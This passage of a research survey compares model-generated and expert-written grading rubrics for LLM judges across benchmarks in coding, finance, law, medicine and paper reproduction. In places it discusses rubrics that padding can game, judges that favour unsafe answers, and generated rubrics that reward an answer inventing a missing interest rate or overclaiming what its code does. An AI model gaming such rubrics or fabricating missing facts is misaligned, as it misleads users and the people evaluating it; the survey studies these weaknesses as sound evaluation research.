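Even with expert rubrics, no judge in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison was much more than 85% accurate. Some of the pairs the judges got wrong are probably close calls, since people using the same rubrics disagreed with the recorded preference on 8 of the 100 pairs in the human test. In other cases, the judge had the right criteria but applied them incorrectly.

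In one coding task, the rubric made it essential to supply a complete replacement for a function that places planets. Only one answer did so. The judge noted that the other answer did not, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

Another judge gave too little weight to what mattered most. The task was to write a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. One answer was a screenplay with an invented player. The other named a real player, but it wasn't a screenplay and it placed him in college football. The judge noted that both answers failed the NFL requirement, then picked the screenplay because it met four of the five criteria.

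Sometimes the rubric doesn't determine which answer is better. When two answers about drinking enough water met every criterion, the judge preferred one because it fitted better with healthy habits, which wasn't one of the criteria. A formula applied to the criteria would have produced a tie. Judges were also reluctant to reject both answers when neither did the job. In a task about converting database queries, one judge preferred the code that compiled, even though the part meant to do the conversion contained only comments.

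Combining the criterion scores with an explicit formula could prevent some of these errors. If including the complete function were a hard rule, the judge's preference for the other answer's explanation couldn't outweigh it. But the screenplay would still win if the rubric weighted all five criteria equally, so the weights have to reflect what people care about.

### Whether the gap carries over to ordinary tasks

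Zhang and colleagues conclude that rubric quality is the main obstacle to reliable automatic judging. Their evidence supports this well for the pairs they chose, but the size of the gap may not be the same in everyday use.

RubricBench selects pairs in which length and polish can mislead a judge, which lowers the scores of judges without a rubric. On such pairs, almost anything that draws the judge's attention away from those features will help. Without a rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people 67.1% of the time on the unfiltered pairs from PPE, one of RubricBench's sources, while GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, scored only 40.2% on RubricBench. Generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's score on PPE but raised GPT-4o mini's on RubricBench. The models and procedures differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it shows that a gain on misleading pairs doesn't guarantee one on ordinary pairs.

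RubricBench's selection of pairs probably also widens the gap between generated and expert rubrics. Pairs could qualify because the instruction had unstated requirements, which a generator is likely to miss. If one in five pairs in everyday use were as difficult as those in RubricBench, and both kinds of rubric did equally well on the rest, a 25-point gap would shrink to 5 points overall. Expert rubrics would probably still be better, but we can't tell by how much without expert rubrics for the unfiltered pairs.

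Asgari and colleagues tested generated checklists on data that wasn't chosen to mislead judges. In SummEdits, people labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original text. In RAGTruth, people marked unsupported claims in summaries and answers based on supplied documents. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ten questions for each dataset, ranked by importance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 used them to judge the answers. An answer passed only if it got a "yes" on every question. The table shows the percentage of good answers that passed and of bad answers that failed.

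| Number of questions | SummEdits, good passed | SummEdits, bad failed | RAGTruth, good passed | RAGTruth, bad failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| 3 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 55.6 | 96.2 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 41.2 | 95.0 |

Half of the answers in each dataset were good, so overall accuracy is the average of the two percentages. With the ten-question checklist, accuracy fell from about 84% to 80% on SummEdits and from about 84% to 68% on RAGTruth. The three-question checklist did about as well as no checklist on RAGTruth.

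One grading question for RAGTruth ruled out conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supports, and more than half of the good answers in the question-answering part failed it. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference, and the human annotators had accepted such inference.

The strict pass rule made this worse. If ten questions each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and the errors are independent, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of good answers will pass. When Sonnet read the same ten criteria as a paragraph and gave one verdict, 75.0% of the good RAGTruth answers passed. Each checklist also covered a whole dataset, so the results don't show that instance-specific rubrics with weighted scores would do as much harm.

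### When a rubric helps, does nothing or does harm

A rubric helps most when the judge could recognise a fault but wouldn't otherwise look for it. In Asgari and colleagues' security task, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a planted weakness, apparently because it hadn't been told to check whether the report was complete. With six hand-written questions, it caught every flawed report and still passed 96% of the correct ones. The person who wrote the questions knew which weaknesses were there, which made this a favourable case. But a generated rubric can help in the same way with a user's word limit or a required topic, because the generator can find these in the task and the judge can check them.

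A criterion changes little if both answers meet it or the judge was already considering it. This may be why generated rubrics help strong judges less. For example, GPT-5.4 already considers whether an explanation is clear, and a criterion about clarity won't help it identify which of two clear proofs is wrong.

A rubric is most likely to do harm when it rewards things the user didn't need. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Canberra", graded with one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores 2/3, while a correct answer that meets neither scores 1/3. A larger weight for correctness would fix this rubric, but only if the generator identifies correctness as more important.

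In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user wants an email to sell website speed services and asks for it to be as short as possible. The first rubric limits the email to 100 words. The refined rubric replaces that limit with a general criterion about brevity and has 30 criteria in total, including criteria for case studies, statistics, an analogy and an outline of the process. An email that met most of them would be far longer than the user wanted. The same method gave the best overall accuracy on PPE, so a method can work well on average and still produce some bad rubrics.

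A harmful rubric is hard to spot by reading it. Yang and colleagues had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked two other models which version was better. When the models compared the rubrics' text, DeepSeek V4 Flash picked the original 72% of the time on RubricBench and 40% on HealthBench, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked it 36% and 15% of the time. Both models were more accurate when they compared answers written to satisfy each version, scoring between 76% and 91% on these two benchmarks.

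A more direct test is to try the rubric on a set of answers that people have already judged, but the set needs enough good answers. One of Asgari and colleagues' generated checklists failed 98.6% of flawed security reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a set in which 90% of the reports were flawed, but 52% if half were flawed.

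## How generated criteria compare with those experts write

On RubricBench, judges were far more accurate with expert rubrics than with rubrics they generated themselves. The two kinds also have fairly little in common. Zhang and colleagues generated rubrics with five methods and used a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to check whether each generated criterion appeared in the expert rubric for the same task. Earlier sections cover four of the methods, and the fifth, Auto-Rubric, extracts criteria meant to apply across tasks.

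| Method | Criteria per task | Rubric recall | Unmatched rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

The methods that wrote longer rubrics recovered more of the expert criteria, but not efficiently. An OpenRubrics rubric has about 15 criteria, and about four of them match something in the expert rubric. Most expert rubrics have four to six criteria, so OpenRubrics's recall of 47.5% means those four cover just two or three expert criteria, and some of them must repeat each other. CheckEval had the highest recall, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its use of quality dimensions that people chose.

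### Taking the request for granted

Zhang and colleagues present three cases in which the generated rubric led to the wrong verdict. In all three, the expert criteria missing from that rubric concern whether the assistant can or should do what the user asked.

One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The expert rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it rather than guess. The generated rubric checks only the arithmetic, whatever rate the answer assumes. An answer that made up a rate of 3% passed the generated rubric, and one that asked for the rate failed it because it contained no number.

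Another user asked for Java code to convert database queries from one language to another in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The expert rubric requires the answer to say so and to list the cases its code supports. The generated rubric instead requires a particular software library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. The third request was for explicit content about a real person. The expert rubric requires a refusal, while the generated rubric rewards detail.

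Three hand-picked cases don't show how common the problem is, but the safety results suggest it isn't rare. Judges picked the preferred answer in only 25% to 39% of the safety pairs when they used generated rubrics, compared with about 90% when they used expert rubrics.

The prompt may partly explain the missing criteria. The version of OpenRubrics in this test asks for a checklist to judge whether an answer strictly follows every directive in the instruction. A generator that follows this prompt will tend to treat the instruction as possible, complete and acceptable. A useful test would be to add one line asking the generator to check first whether it is, and see if this recovers some of the missing criteria.

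### Strict criteria that the task doesn't need

The library requirement in the Java rubric is strict but unnecessary. To measure how common such criteria are, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 574 expert criteria and 732 generated ones from 1 to 5 on how rigid each criterion is and, separately, how necessary it is to what the user wanted.

| | Expert criteria | Generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
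| Lowest rating for necessity | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| Highest rating for rigidity | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Rigid but not very necessary | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| Correlation between rigidity and necessity | 0.306 | 0.133 |

The last row may be the most useful. The strict criteria that experts write tend to be about something the task needs, which is less often true of the strict criteria that models generate.

The differences are fairly small, though, and the ratings come from a single model. That model gave one in ten of the experts' criteria its lowest rating for necessity, which is meant for invented or irrelevant requirements. Either the experts wrote a good number of pointless criteria, or the model rated some useful ones too low.

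### Why an unmatched criterion may still be sound

The same ratings suggest that most unmatched criteria aren't useless. Between 54% and 76% of generated criteria matched nothing in the expert rubric, but the model rated only 17.9% of the criteria it assessed as invented or irrelevant. Even if all of these were unmatched, most unmatched criteria would have at least some connection with the task.

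Sound criteria go unmatched partly because the matching rule is very strict. A generated criterion has to pass and fail practically the same answers as the expert one. Suppose the expert rubric for the mould question requires answers to tell the reader to find and stop the source of the damp. A generated rubric might have one criterion about checking the extractor fan and another about looking for a leaking pipe. Neither would match, because each is narrower than the expert's and the rule doesn't combine partial overlaps. The generated rubric would get two unmatched criteria and no credit for recall, even though together they test much of what the expert criterion does.

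The expert rubrics were also short by design, since they contain only essential conditions that two annotators agreed on. If only one annotator thought of a point, a generated criterion making the same point would probably count as unmatched. A generated rubric can therefore have a high unmatched rate and still contain many good ideas, although the criteria expressing them can outweigh the two or three that decide which answer is better.

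Some of the matches are also wrong. People who checked 200 generated criteria agreed with the matching model on 79% of them. If about 70% of those criteria really had no match, even a model that rejected every criterion would have reached 70% agreement. The rates in the first table are accurate enough to show a large gap between expert and generated rubrics, but not to rank methods that are a few points apart.

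### Specialist checklists

RubricBench mostly contains everyday requests, for which a careful person can write the criteria. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and chemistry. Each type of task has one checklist, which specialists designed themselves or refined from an existing professional protocol. The specialists spent more than 10 hours on the checklist for summarising legal cases.

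The checklists range from 5 to 41 items. Ruan and colleagues concluded that models couldn't yet write criteria as good as the experts', and they consider WildBench's model-written checklists weak on field-specific requirements. A lawyer, for example, needs a case summary to identify the cause of action, the statute or constitutional provision it rests on, and the remedy sought. A checklist about clarity and completeness wouldn't ensure that the summary includes any of these.

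Criteria also need to test whether the content is correct, not just whether the right topics appear. When Ruan and colleagues tested 11 models on the tasks, the models' answers included something for more than 67% of the checklist items, but the content was often wrong. The best model scored only 26.8% when a judge compared its answers with an expert's. A criterion that checks only whether a summary states the remedy sought would pass many summaries that state the wrong one.

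These are 2025 models, and the finance study described below suggests that newer generators do better, at least when they can research the correct values.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Matching can show that two rubrics differ, but not what is wrong with either. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, by Aich, Qi and colleagues, names the defects. Three experts wrote critiques of 85 rubrics from five sources, two human-written and three generated. GPT-5.2 grouped the first critiques into possible types of defect, which the experts then revised over several rounds.

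| Defect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The rubric doesn't explain an evaluative word | "The answer is engaging" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge has to check a fact without being given it | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices |
| Non-atomic criterion | One item combines several requirements | Clear, accurate and concise, for 10 points |
| Missing criterion | Nothing checks a requirement in the prompt | No check for a subject line the user asked for |
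| Rigidity | The rubric is stricter than the prompt | Requiring one Java library |
| Redundancy | Several criteria reward the same thing | "Clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Hackability | Padding is enough for a top score | At least ten pros and ten cons |
| Misalignment | The rubric grades a different task | Academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh the main one | A memo's filename worth more than its recommendation |

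The Java example comes from RubricBench, and the others are from the taxonomy or based on it.

Only one of the nine defects is an omission, and it is probably the hardest to notice. A reader can find the other eight by reading the rubric, but to find a missing criterion they have to work out independently what the task requires. Even the taxonomy covers only requirements that the prompt states or clearly implies, such as the word count in a request for a 200-word email. A prompt about cleaning mould doesn't imply a ban on mixing bleach with ammonia in the same way.

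People's rubrics contributed to this list too, so it isn't a list of mistakes that only models make.

### Whether the two kinds of rubric rank answers alike

Two rubrics with different criteria can still rank answers in the same order. Tkachenko and colleagues tested this for six generation methods, including their own, Rubricon, which repeatedly adds and removes criteria. They used four benchmarks with expert rubrics: ProfBench and PRBench for professional work, ACE for consumer questions such as shopping and DIY, and HealthBench. For each task, a judge scored answers from eight models with both the generated and the expert rubric. The table shows the average rank correlation.

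| Method | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 0.428 |
| Recursive rubric decomposition | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 0.393 |
| Coding agent, free to choose its own procedure | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| Lv and colleagues' trained generator, with extra material | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.279 | 0.300 |
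| Lv and colleagues' trained generator, task only | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 0.246 |
| OpenRubrics, task only | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 0.167 |

An average correlation of 0.428 is well above chance but far from close agreement. With eight answers, a correlation of this size usually means that the generated and expert rubrics put about two thirds of the pairs in the same order, compared with half by guessing. A generated rubric like this could help compare models over hundreds of tasks but would be a weak substitute for the expert rubric on any one task.

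The table isn't a fair ranking of the methods because they had different resources. The top three used GPT-5.1, while the trained generators are much smaller models. The top three also received sample answers and, where available, material from experts. On PRBench this included an expert's step-by-step reasoning, which may explain why the correlations were highest there. Giving the same kind of material to Lv and colleagues' generator raised its correlation on PRBench from 0.226 to 0.353. But it lowered the correlation on ProfBench, where the only extra material was sample answers. ProfBench has only 28 tasks, so the drop may be due to chance.

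Before any refinement, a single call to GPT-5.1 with this material produced rubrics that averaged 0.359, better than four of the six methods in the table. Rubricon's refinement added 0.07, but the choice of model and the material it was given seem to matter more here than the procedure.

The comparison has no second expert rubric for each task, so it doesn't show how closely a generated rubric could be expected to match an expert's. Two physicians who independently wrote rubrics for the same question wouldn't agree perfectly. If their rubrics correlated at 0.5, 0.428 would be close to the best possible result, but it would be poor if they correlated at 0.9.

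### Finance rubrics that include the answer

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) got closer to expert scores in a field where many criteria depend on exact figures. Experts write general guidance once, such as what evidence is acceptable and how to divide the points. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol then searches for sources and runs calculations to find the correct values. Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and repeats the calculations, and a person steps in if the rubric fails the final checks.

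The researchers compared the result with five simpler methods on three finance benchmarks. Direct generation calls the same writer model once. Qworld expands the question into scenarios and perspectives, and EvalAgent collects criteria from web pages. In the table, agreement is Kendall's τ between the generated and expert rubrics' rankings of answers from eight models. Coverage is the share of expert criteria that appear in the generated rubric with the same expected value, such as the correct revenue figure.

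| Method | BigFinanceBench: agreement | Coverage | FrontierFinance: agreement | Coverage | Finance Agent: agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinAutoRubric | 0.616 | 60.8% | 0.510 | 40.7% | 0.678 | 80.8% |
| Direct generation | 0.488 | 32.5% | 0.494 | 32.9% | 0.579 | 46.4% |
| TICK | 0.522 | 20.5% | 0.499 | 13.4% | 0.620 | 19.0% |
| RocketEval | 0.499 | 22.2% | 0.419 | 17.1% | 0.613 | 28.0% |
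| EvalAgent | 0.491 | 24.2% | 0.536 | 21.5% | 0.549 | 19.3% |
| Qworld | 0.423 | 24.1% | 0.345 | 17.1% | 0.542 | 16.9% |

FinAutoRubric included far more of the experts' values than the other methods did. Most of this advantage seems to come from its reviews. Without them, its coverage on BigFinanceBench fell from 60.8% to 41.9%, and its agreement fell from 0.616 to 0.523.

The reviews also removed some strict but unnecessary requirements. One question asked for two measures of the retailer QVC's debt. The first draft gave as many points to an intermediate figure as to each of the two measures. It also required every input to come from a primary filing, though nobody had asked for that. The review dropped that requirement and moved points to the two measures.

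FinAutoRubric's advantage is less clear in ranking answers than in coverage. On BigFinanceBench, it was clearly ahead of four methods and probably ahead of TICK. On the other two benchmarks, its differences from the best alternative could be due to chance. TICK came second in agreement on two of the three benchmarks, even though its coverage was only about 20%. Apparently a rubric can rank eight models' answers fairly well while leaving out most of the expected values, perhaps because models that get one thing right tend to get others right too.

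Recall is an even worse guide to quality when matching ignores expected values. Lee, Yun and colleagues also counted two criteria as a match if they made the same demand, whatever the expected value. Under this rule, the simpler methods covered 47% to 95% of the expert criteria, and Qworld and EvalAgent beat FinAutoRubric on every benchmark. Yet Qworld's rankings agreed least with the experts' on all three. A long list of topics can achieve high recall without specifying for the judge what a correct answer contains. This is a reason to be cautious about using rubric recall to measure quality, including in the RubricBench results.

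Two rubrics can also agree on order but give different scores. FinAutoRubric's scores differed from the expert rubric's by an average of 19 to 22 points out of 100. This matters little for comparing models, but it could easily change whether an answer passes.

### What the analysts preferred

Lee, Yun and colleagues also showed three experienced analysts the expert rubric and the FinAutoRubric one for 45 questions, without telling them which was which, and asked which they would rather grade with. Each analyst significantly preferred the generated rubrics.

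This is the best evidence so far that a generated rubric can satisfy specialists, but it has weaknesses. The analysts worked for the company that developed the system, and the system's bank of reusable criteria was based on questions from the company's in-house analysts, so it may reflect their habits. The analysts also had no reference answers. A rubric full of exact figures looks authoritative, and checking those figures would have taken much longer than reading them. A rubric that people want to use also doesn't necessarily give more accurate scores.

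Some of their objections concerned taste, such as whether a rubric should award points for intermediate steps. Others were real faults in the generated rubrics, including missing steps, inputs the question didn't ask for, too many points for a minor part, and overly wide numerical tolerances.

The preference was strongest on FrontierFinance, where scores from the generated and expert rubrics differed most. Its expert rubrics list many facts not requested in the question. If the analysts were right, flaws in the expert rubrics caused some of the disagreement.

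The system also costs more than the simpler methods because each question needs long sessions with two models. It could still be much cheaper than having experts write each rubric, especially in finance, where the correct figures change with every new filing.

### Reproducing research papers

*Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses PaperBench, a task with even more detail to check. PaperBench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the experiments in a research paper, and each paper needs its own rubric. Hong and colleagues converted the existing rubrics into checklists and generated new ones with two models in four settings, some of which gave the generator extra help.

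The additional help brought scores much closer to those from the reference rubrics. In the best setting, agreement approached the human baseline. The content of the criteria improved much less. As in the finance study, the rubrics did not match equally well in content and in scores, but this time the scores looked closer than the content.

Hong and colleagues also found that generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, gave scores that were too high, and adapted less to the field of the paper. The first two faults could easily be connected. Suppose a reproduction has one difficult experiment and four routine steps. If each has one criterion and all criteria have equal weight, an agent that fails only the experiment scores 80%. If the generator splits each routine step into three criteria but leaves the experiment as one, the same agent scores 12/13, or 92%. The ranking of the agents may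 not change, so the problem can be undetectable from rank correlation.

### How good the expert rubrics are

Expert rubrics, which all these comparisons treat as the reference, have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues left out ProfBench's chemistry tasks because the criteria were sometimes vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on its physicians' rubrics, so they used those answers as examples rather than as ideal responses. Lee, Yun and colleagues report confirmed errors in the expert finance rubrics.

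The weights experts assign may also be wrong. Aich and colleagues examined 60 expert rubrics for professional tasks and computer work. They had a panel of five simulated experts vote on whether each criterion was essential, then correlated the votes with the weights. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could calculate it, so in those 10, the criteria the panel judged less essential tended to carry more weight.

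The panel consisted of five personas played by GPT-5.5, so the result shows only that experts and a model disagreed. Five votes also give only a rough measure of importance. The average correlation was just 0.195, and with that much noise, some rubrics would have negative correlations even if their weights were sensible. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 checked the original rubrics for defects and passed only 18% of them. The researchers had assumed these rubrics were sound, so either the model was far too critical or the experts' rubrics had more defects than the researchers thought.

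Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *JudgmentBench*. They asked practising lawyers to evaluate the same work in two ways, by scoring it against an expert rubric and by choosing the better of two pieces. The 30 tasks included drafting arguments against a court brief and finding the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it.

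For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 produced three pieces of work, each from a prompt designed to give a different level of quality. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience had compared several ways of creating such differences and judged this method realistic. The lawyers in the study then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
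| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments consistent with the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |

The pairwise choices also took less than half as long, and the pattern was the same when models did the grading.

The second row makes the gap look much smaller because the correlation pools about 17 choices for each pair. If each choice is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority will be right about 64% of the time. Pairwise choice has an advantage, but a single lawyer's choice was wrong about a third of the time, so collecting only one judgment per pair is unlikely to give a correlation near 0.9.

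### What this means for the comparisons

If these results hold elsewhere, correlation with an expert rubric is a poor measure of a generated one. A generated rubric that ranked the three pieces of legal work in exactly the intended order every time would have an average correlation of only 0.150 with the lawyers' rubric scores, because that is how well those scores follow the intended order. A generated rubric that copied the expert rubric's mistakes would have a higher correlation. The correlations in Tkachenko and colleagues' table therefore measure similarity to the experts' rubrics, which may be quite different from how well a rubric identifies good answers.

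*JudgmentBench* doesn't show that the generated rubrics are better than they look, because it compared expert rubrics with pairwise choices, not with generated rubrics. A low correlation between generated and expert rubrics could come from a bad generated rubric, a bad expert rubric or both. The paper's figure of 0.150 also shouldn't be applied directly to other benchmarks, because it comes from one field and from three answers by the same model, which may differ less than answers by eight different models. Finance rubrics with exact figures are probably more dependable than rubrics for legal drafting, where lawyers can reasonably disagree about what makes a brief persuasive.

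The intended order is also open to question, because the researchers created it with prompts that may not have changed quality as intended. If the prompts mainly affected polish and overall judgement, a lawyer comparing two pieces would notice the difference, but both might rightly get the same score under a rubric about specific legal points.

In RubricBench, by contrast, expert rubrics did well on a measure of accuracy that doesn't assume they are right, because it compares verdicts with people's preferences. The two studies' results may differ partly because of how the researchers chose the answers. On RubricBench's misleading pairs, a judge benefits from criteria that direct attention away from first impressions. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's overall impression was apparently a good guide to the difference the researchers had created.

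A fairer test would be to score the same answers with expert and generated rubrics and check which scores better predict experts' pairwise choices. Yang, Chen and colleagues have released the tasks, rubric scores and choices, so a researcher would only need to generate the rubrics and run a judge. Thirty tasks are too few to detect a small difference, but enough to show whether expert rubrics have roughly as large an advantage in law as they do on RubricBench.

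## Whether models leave out the failures they are prone to

A model that answers a question about mould by telling someone to mix bleach with ammonia probably failed to account for the danger. If the same model writes a rubric for that question, it may overlook the danger again and include no criterion against it. This would be an own-failure omission, in which a criterion is missing because the generator has the weakness that the criterion would catch. Comparisons with expert rubrics show that generated rubrics leave out a good deal, but they don't show whether the omissions tend to match the errors in the generator's own answers.

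If models leave out the failures they are prone to, a rubric is least useful for grading the model that wrote it. A developer who uses the same model to write the answers and the criteria would give high scores to answers with that model's typical faults.

### Why it might happen, and why it might not

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) gives the main reason to expect models to leave out the failures they are prone to, although it studies computer programs, not rubrics. When one model writes a program and then its tests, it is likely to make the same assumptions in both. If it has misread the task, the program does the wrong thing and the tests count that as correct. The same could happen with a rubric, because a criterion works much like a test.

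A model can still list failures it is prone to, because naming a requirement is often easier than meeting it. A model that writes 230 words when the user asked for 200 can still write the criterion "has no more than 200 words", and one that sometimes invents citations can still write that an answer must cite only real sources. To write criteria, a model only has to think of what could go wrong, without having to get everything right at once as it does when answering.

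*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives this counter-argument some support. It inserted errors into medical answers and wrote a criterion for each type. The criteria for fabricated evidence, wrong treatment and over-triage (sending a patient to more urgent care than necessary) often caught the errors. A criterion against fabricated evidence is general enough for almost any model to write, including one that fabricates evidence.

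But not every named fault was easy to detect. On the criterion for failing to ask the patient for information, the judge flagged about 45% of the 500 original answers, which had no inserted errors. It sometimes flagged an answer even after concluding in its reasoning that nothing was missing.

A model therefore seems most likely to leave its own failures out of a rubric when it fails because it doesn't know something, and least likely when it knows the requirement but makes a mistake in carrying it out. In the earlier derivative example, a model that gets the calculus wrong can't put the right answer in a criterion.

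Two other problems can be mistaken for a model omitting the failures it is prone to. One is an omission that all models share. If no model's rubric warns against mixing bleach and ammonia, using a different model to write the rubric won't close the gap. The other is judges' self-preference, which Pombal and colleagues found even though the judges hadn't written the criteria.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested rubrics for comparing generated images, always with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The judge agreed with people 79.2% of the time with its own rubrics, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 75.9% with no rubrics. A model may be slightly better at applying its own criteria, but these results don't show whether those criteria cover the faults in its own answers.

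### A direct test

An experiment could separate own-failure omissions from the other explanations as follows:

1. Several models answer the same tasks, and experts list the defects in each answer without seeing any rubric.
2. Each model writes a rubric for each task without seeing the answers.
3. For each defect, people decide whether any criterion in each rubric would take marks off because of it.

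Let $M(g, a)$ be the share of the defects in answerer $a$'s answers that generator $g$'s rubrics miss. A high value of $M(g, g)$ isn't enough to show an own-failure omission, because $g$ may write poor rubrics for everyone, or its answers may have defects that are hard for anyone to catch. The effect is the excess that remains after allowing for both:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}\left[M(g,g) - R_g - C_g + \bar{M}\right]$$

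Here $n$ is the number of models, $R_g$ is $g$'s average miss rate as a generator, $C_g$ is the average rate at which all the generators miss the defects in $g$'s answers, and $\bar{M}$ is the overall average.

Suppose two models, A and B, produce these miss rates:

| | Defects in A's answers | Defects in B's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's rubrics | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| B's rubrics | 45% | 55% | 50% |
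| Average | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

A is the better generator, and the two models' defects are equally hard to catch. If nothing else mattered, A would miss 45% of its own defects and B would miss 50% of its own. They actually miss 50% and 55%, each 5 points more than expected. Each model's miss rate for the other's defects is also 5 points lower than expected, so each model's miss rate is 10 points higher for its own defects than for the other's.

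Now suppose B's rubrics miss 45% of A's defects, as before, but only 35% of B's own. Both models' rubrics then miss 10 points more of A's defects than of B's, so the excess is 0. A's defects are harder to catch for both models, so the gap in A's rubrics alone doesn't show an own-failure omission.

The test needs a fair amount of expert work. With 100 independent defects per model, an excess measured on two models has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a true excess of 5 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. Choosing models from different companies would also help. If A and B have the same weaknesses, each will miss the other's defects as often as its own, and the excess will be close to 0 even if both leave out their own failures.

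As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test. Skalnes and colleagues have a technique that could help with the third step. They edit an answer so that it passes or fails the criteria in one rubric, then check which verdicts change in another. A researcher could instead remove one defect from an answer and see whether its score on the generated rubric rises. But none of the generators in their main analysis also wrote answers, so Skalnes and colleagues never applied a rubric to answers from the model that generated it.

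### Tests that models write for their own programs

Programming offers the closest parallel, because running a program shows whether it is faulty. Konstantinou and colleagues had five models write programs for tasks from three benchmarks and collected the programs that gave wrong outputs. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then kept the one with the least obvious fault for each task. Each model then wrote tests. A test counted as catching a fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed.

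The models' tests caught about 25% of the faults when written in a new conversation from the task description alone, and about 14% when written after the faulty program in the same conversation. All five models did significantly worse when they wrote the tests after the program.

Writing more tests didn't make up for this. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the program and then checked its work with a series of questions, compared with 4,374 from the task alone, but it caught fewer faults. Tests based on the task alone were often less likely than the others to trigger the faulty behaviour, so the tests written after seeing the program probably missed faults because they listed the wrong output as the expected one. The equivalent in a rubric is a criterion that covers the right subject but gets a fact wrong.

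A sensible precaution, therefore, is to keep the generator from seeing its own answer before it writes the rubric. The evidence that models leave out the failures they are prone to is weaker. Tests written from a fresh start missed 75% of the faults, but Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that were hard to catch. They also report no results for tests of other models' programs, so their study would fill only the two diagonal cells of the table above.

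*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that goes against the simple version of the hypothesis that models leave out the failures they are prone to. Test sets built mainly from model output missed bugs in people's programs more often than bugs in models' programs. The opposite would be more likely if models were especially bad at anticipating their own kind of mistake. Ma and colleagues also found that models' errors cluster together while people's are more varied, and argue that model-written tests concentrate on model-like failures.

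One result from Ma and colleagues points the other way. Models' programs passed the models' own tests much more easily than the official tests from a programming contest, which the researchers interpret as a blind spot. But contest organisers write thorough tests, which are harder for almost any program to pass. Separating these explanations would require running each model's programs on tests written by the other models. The researchers' comparison of bugs has a similar weakness, because the models' bugs may have been easier to find.

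### Requests that a model should question or refuse

Chatbots often make up information that the user left out, or promise more than they can do. The missing interest rate and the database converter, the two RubricBench examples from the previous section, involve these faults, and in both the generated rubric rewarded the fault. In the second example, it passed a converter that claimed to handle every case and failed an answer that explained the limits and offered code for a smaller set of cases.

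These cases fit the hypothesis well, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how the generator would have answered the same requests. If it would have asked for the interest rate, its rubric didn't leave out a failure it is prone to. The prompt's focus on following instructions may also explain the omission.

The safety results allow a slightly better comparison, because they include the same models judging without a rubric. The table gives the percentage of safety pairs in which each judge chose the answer people preferred.

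| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.9 | 35.0 | not given |

DeepSeek usually preferred the wrong answer when it judged without criteria, and writing its own criteria first didn't help. It had no trouble applying the experts' criteria about when to refuse, so whatever led it to prefer the wrong answers seems to have carried over into its rubrics. This weakness is in judging rather than answering, but a model that prefers unsafe answers when it judges might also be more likely to write them.

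This still doesn't show that a model leaves out the failures it is itself prone to. GPT-4o mini had much the same trouble, and Gemini 3 Flash reached only 25.3% with its own rubrics, compared with 91.3% with the experts' rubrics. Three models from three companies did badly on the same roughly 80 pairs, so the results are explained at least as well by all three models leaving out the same things.

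### Questions with no honest definite answer

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied unjustified answers on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 169 tasks, each with a small set of documents and a question that presses for a definite conclusion the documents don't support. The honest response is to explain the obstacle, which may be too little evidence, a conflict between credible sources, or a false premise in the question.

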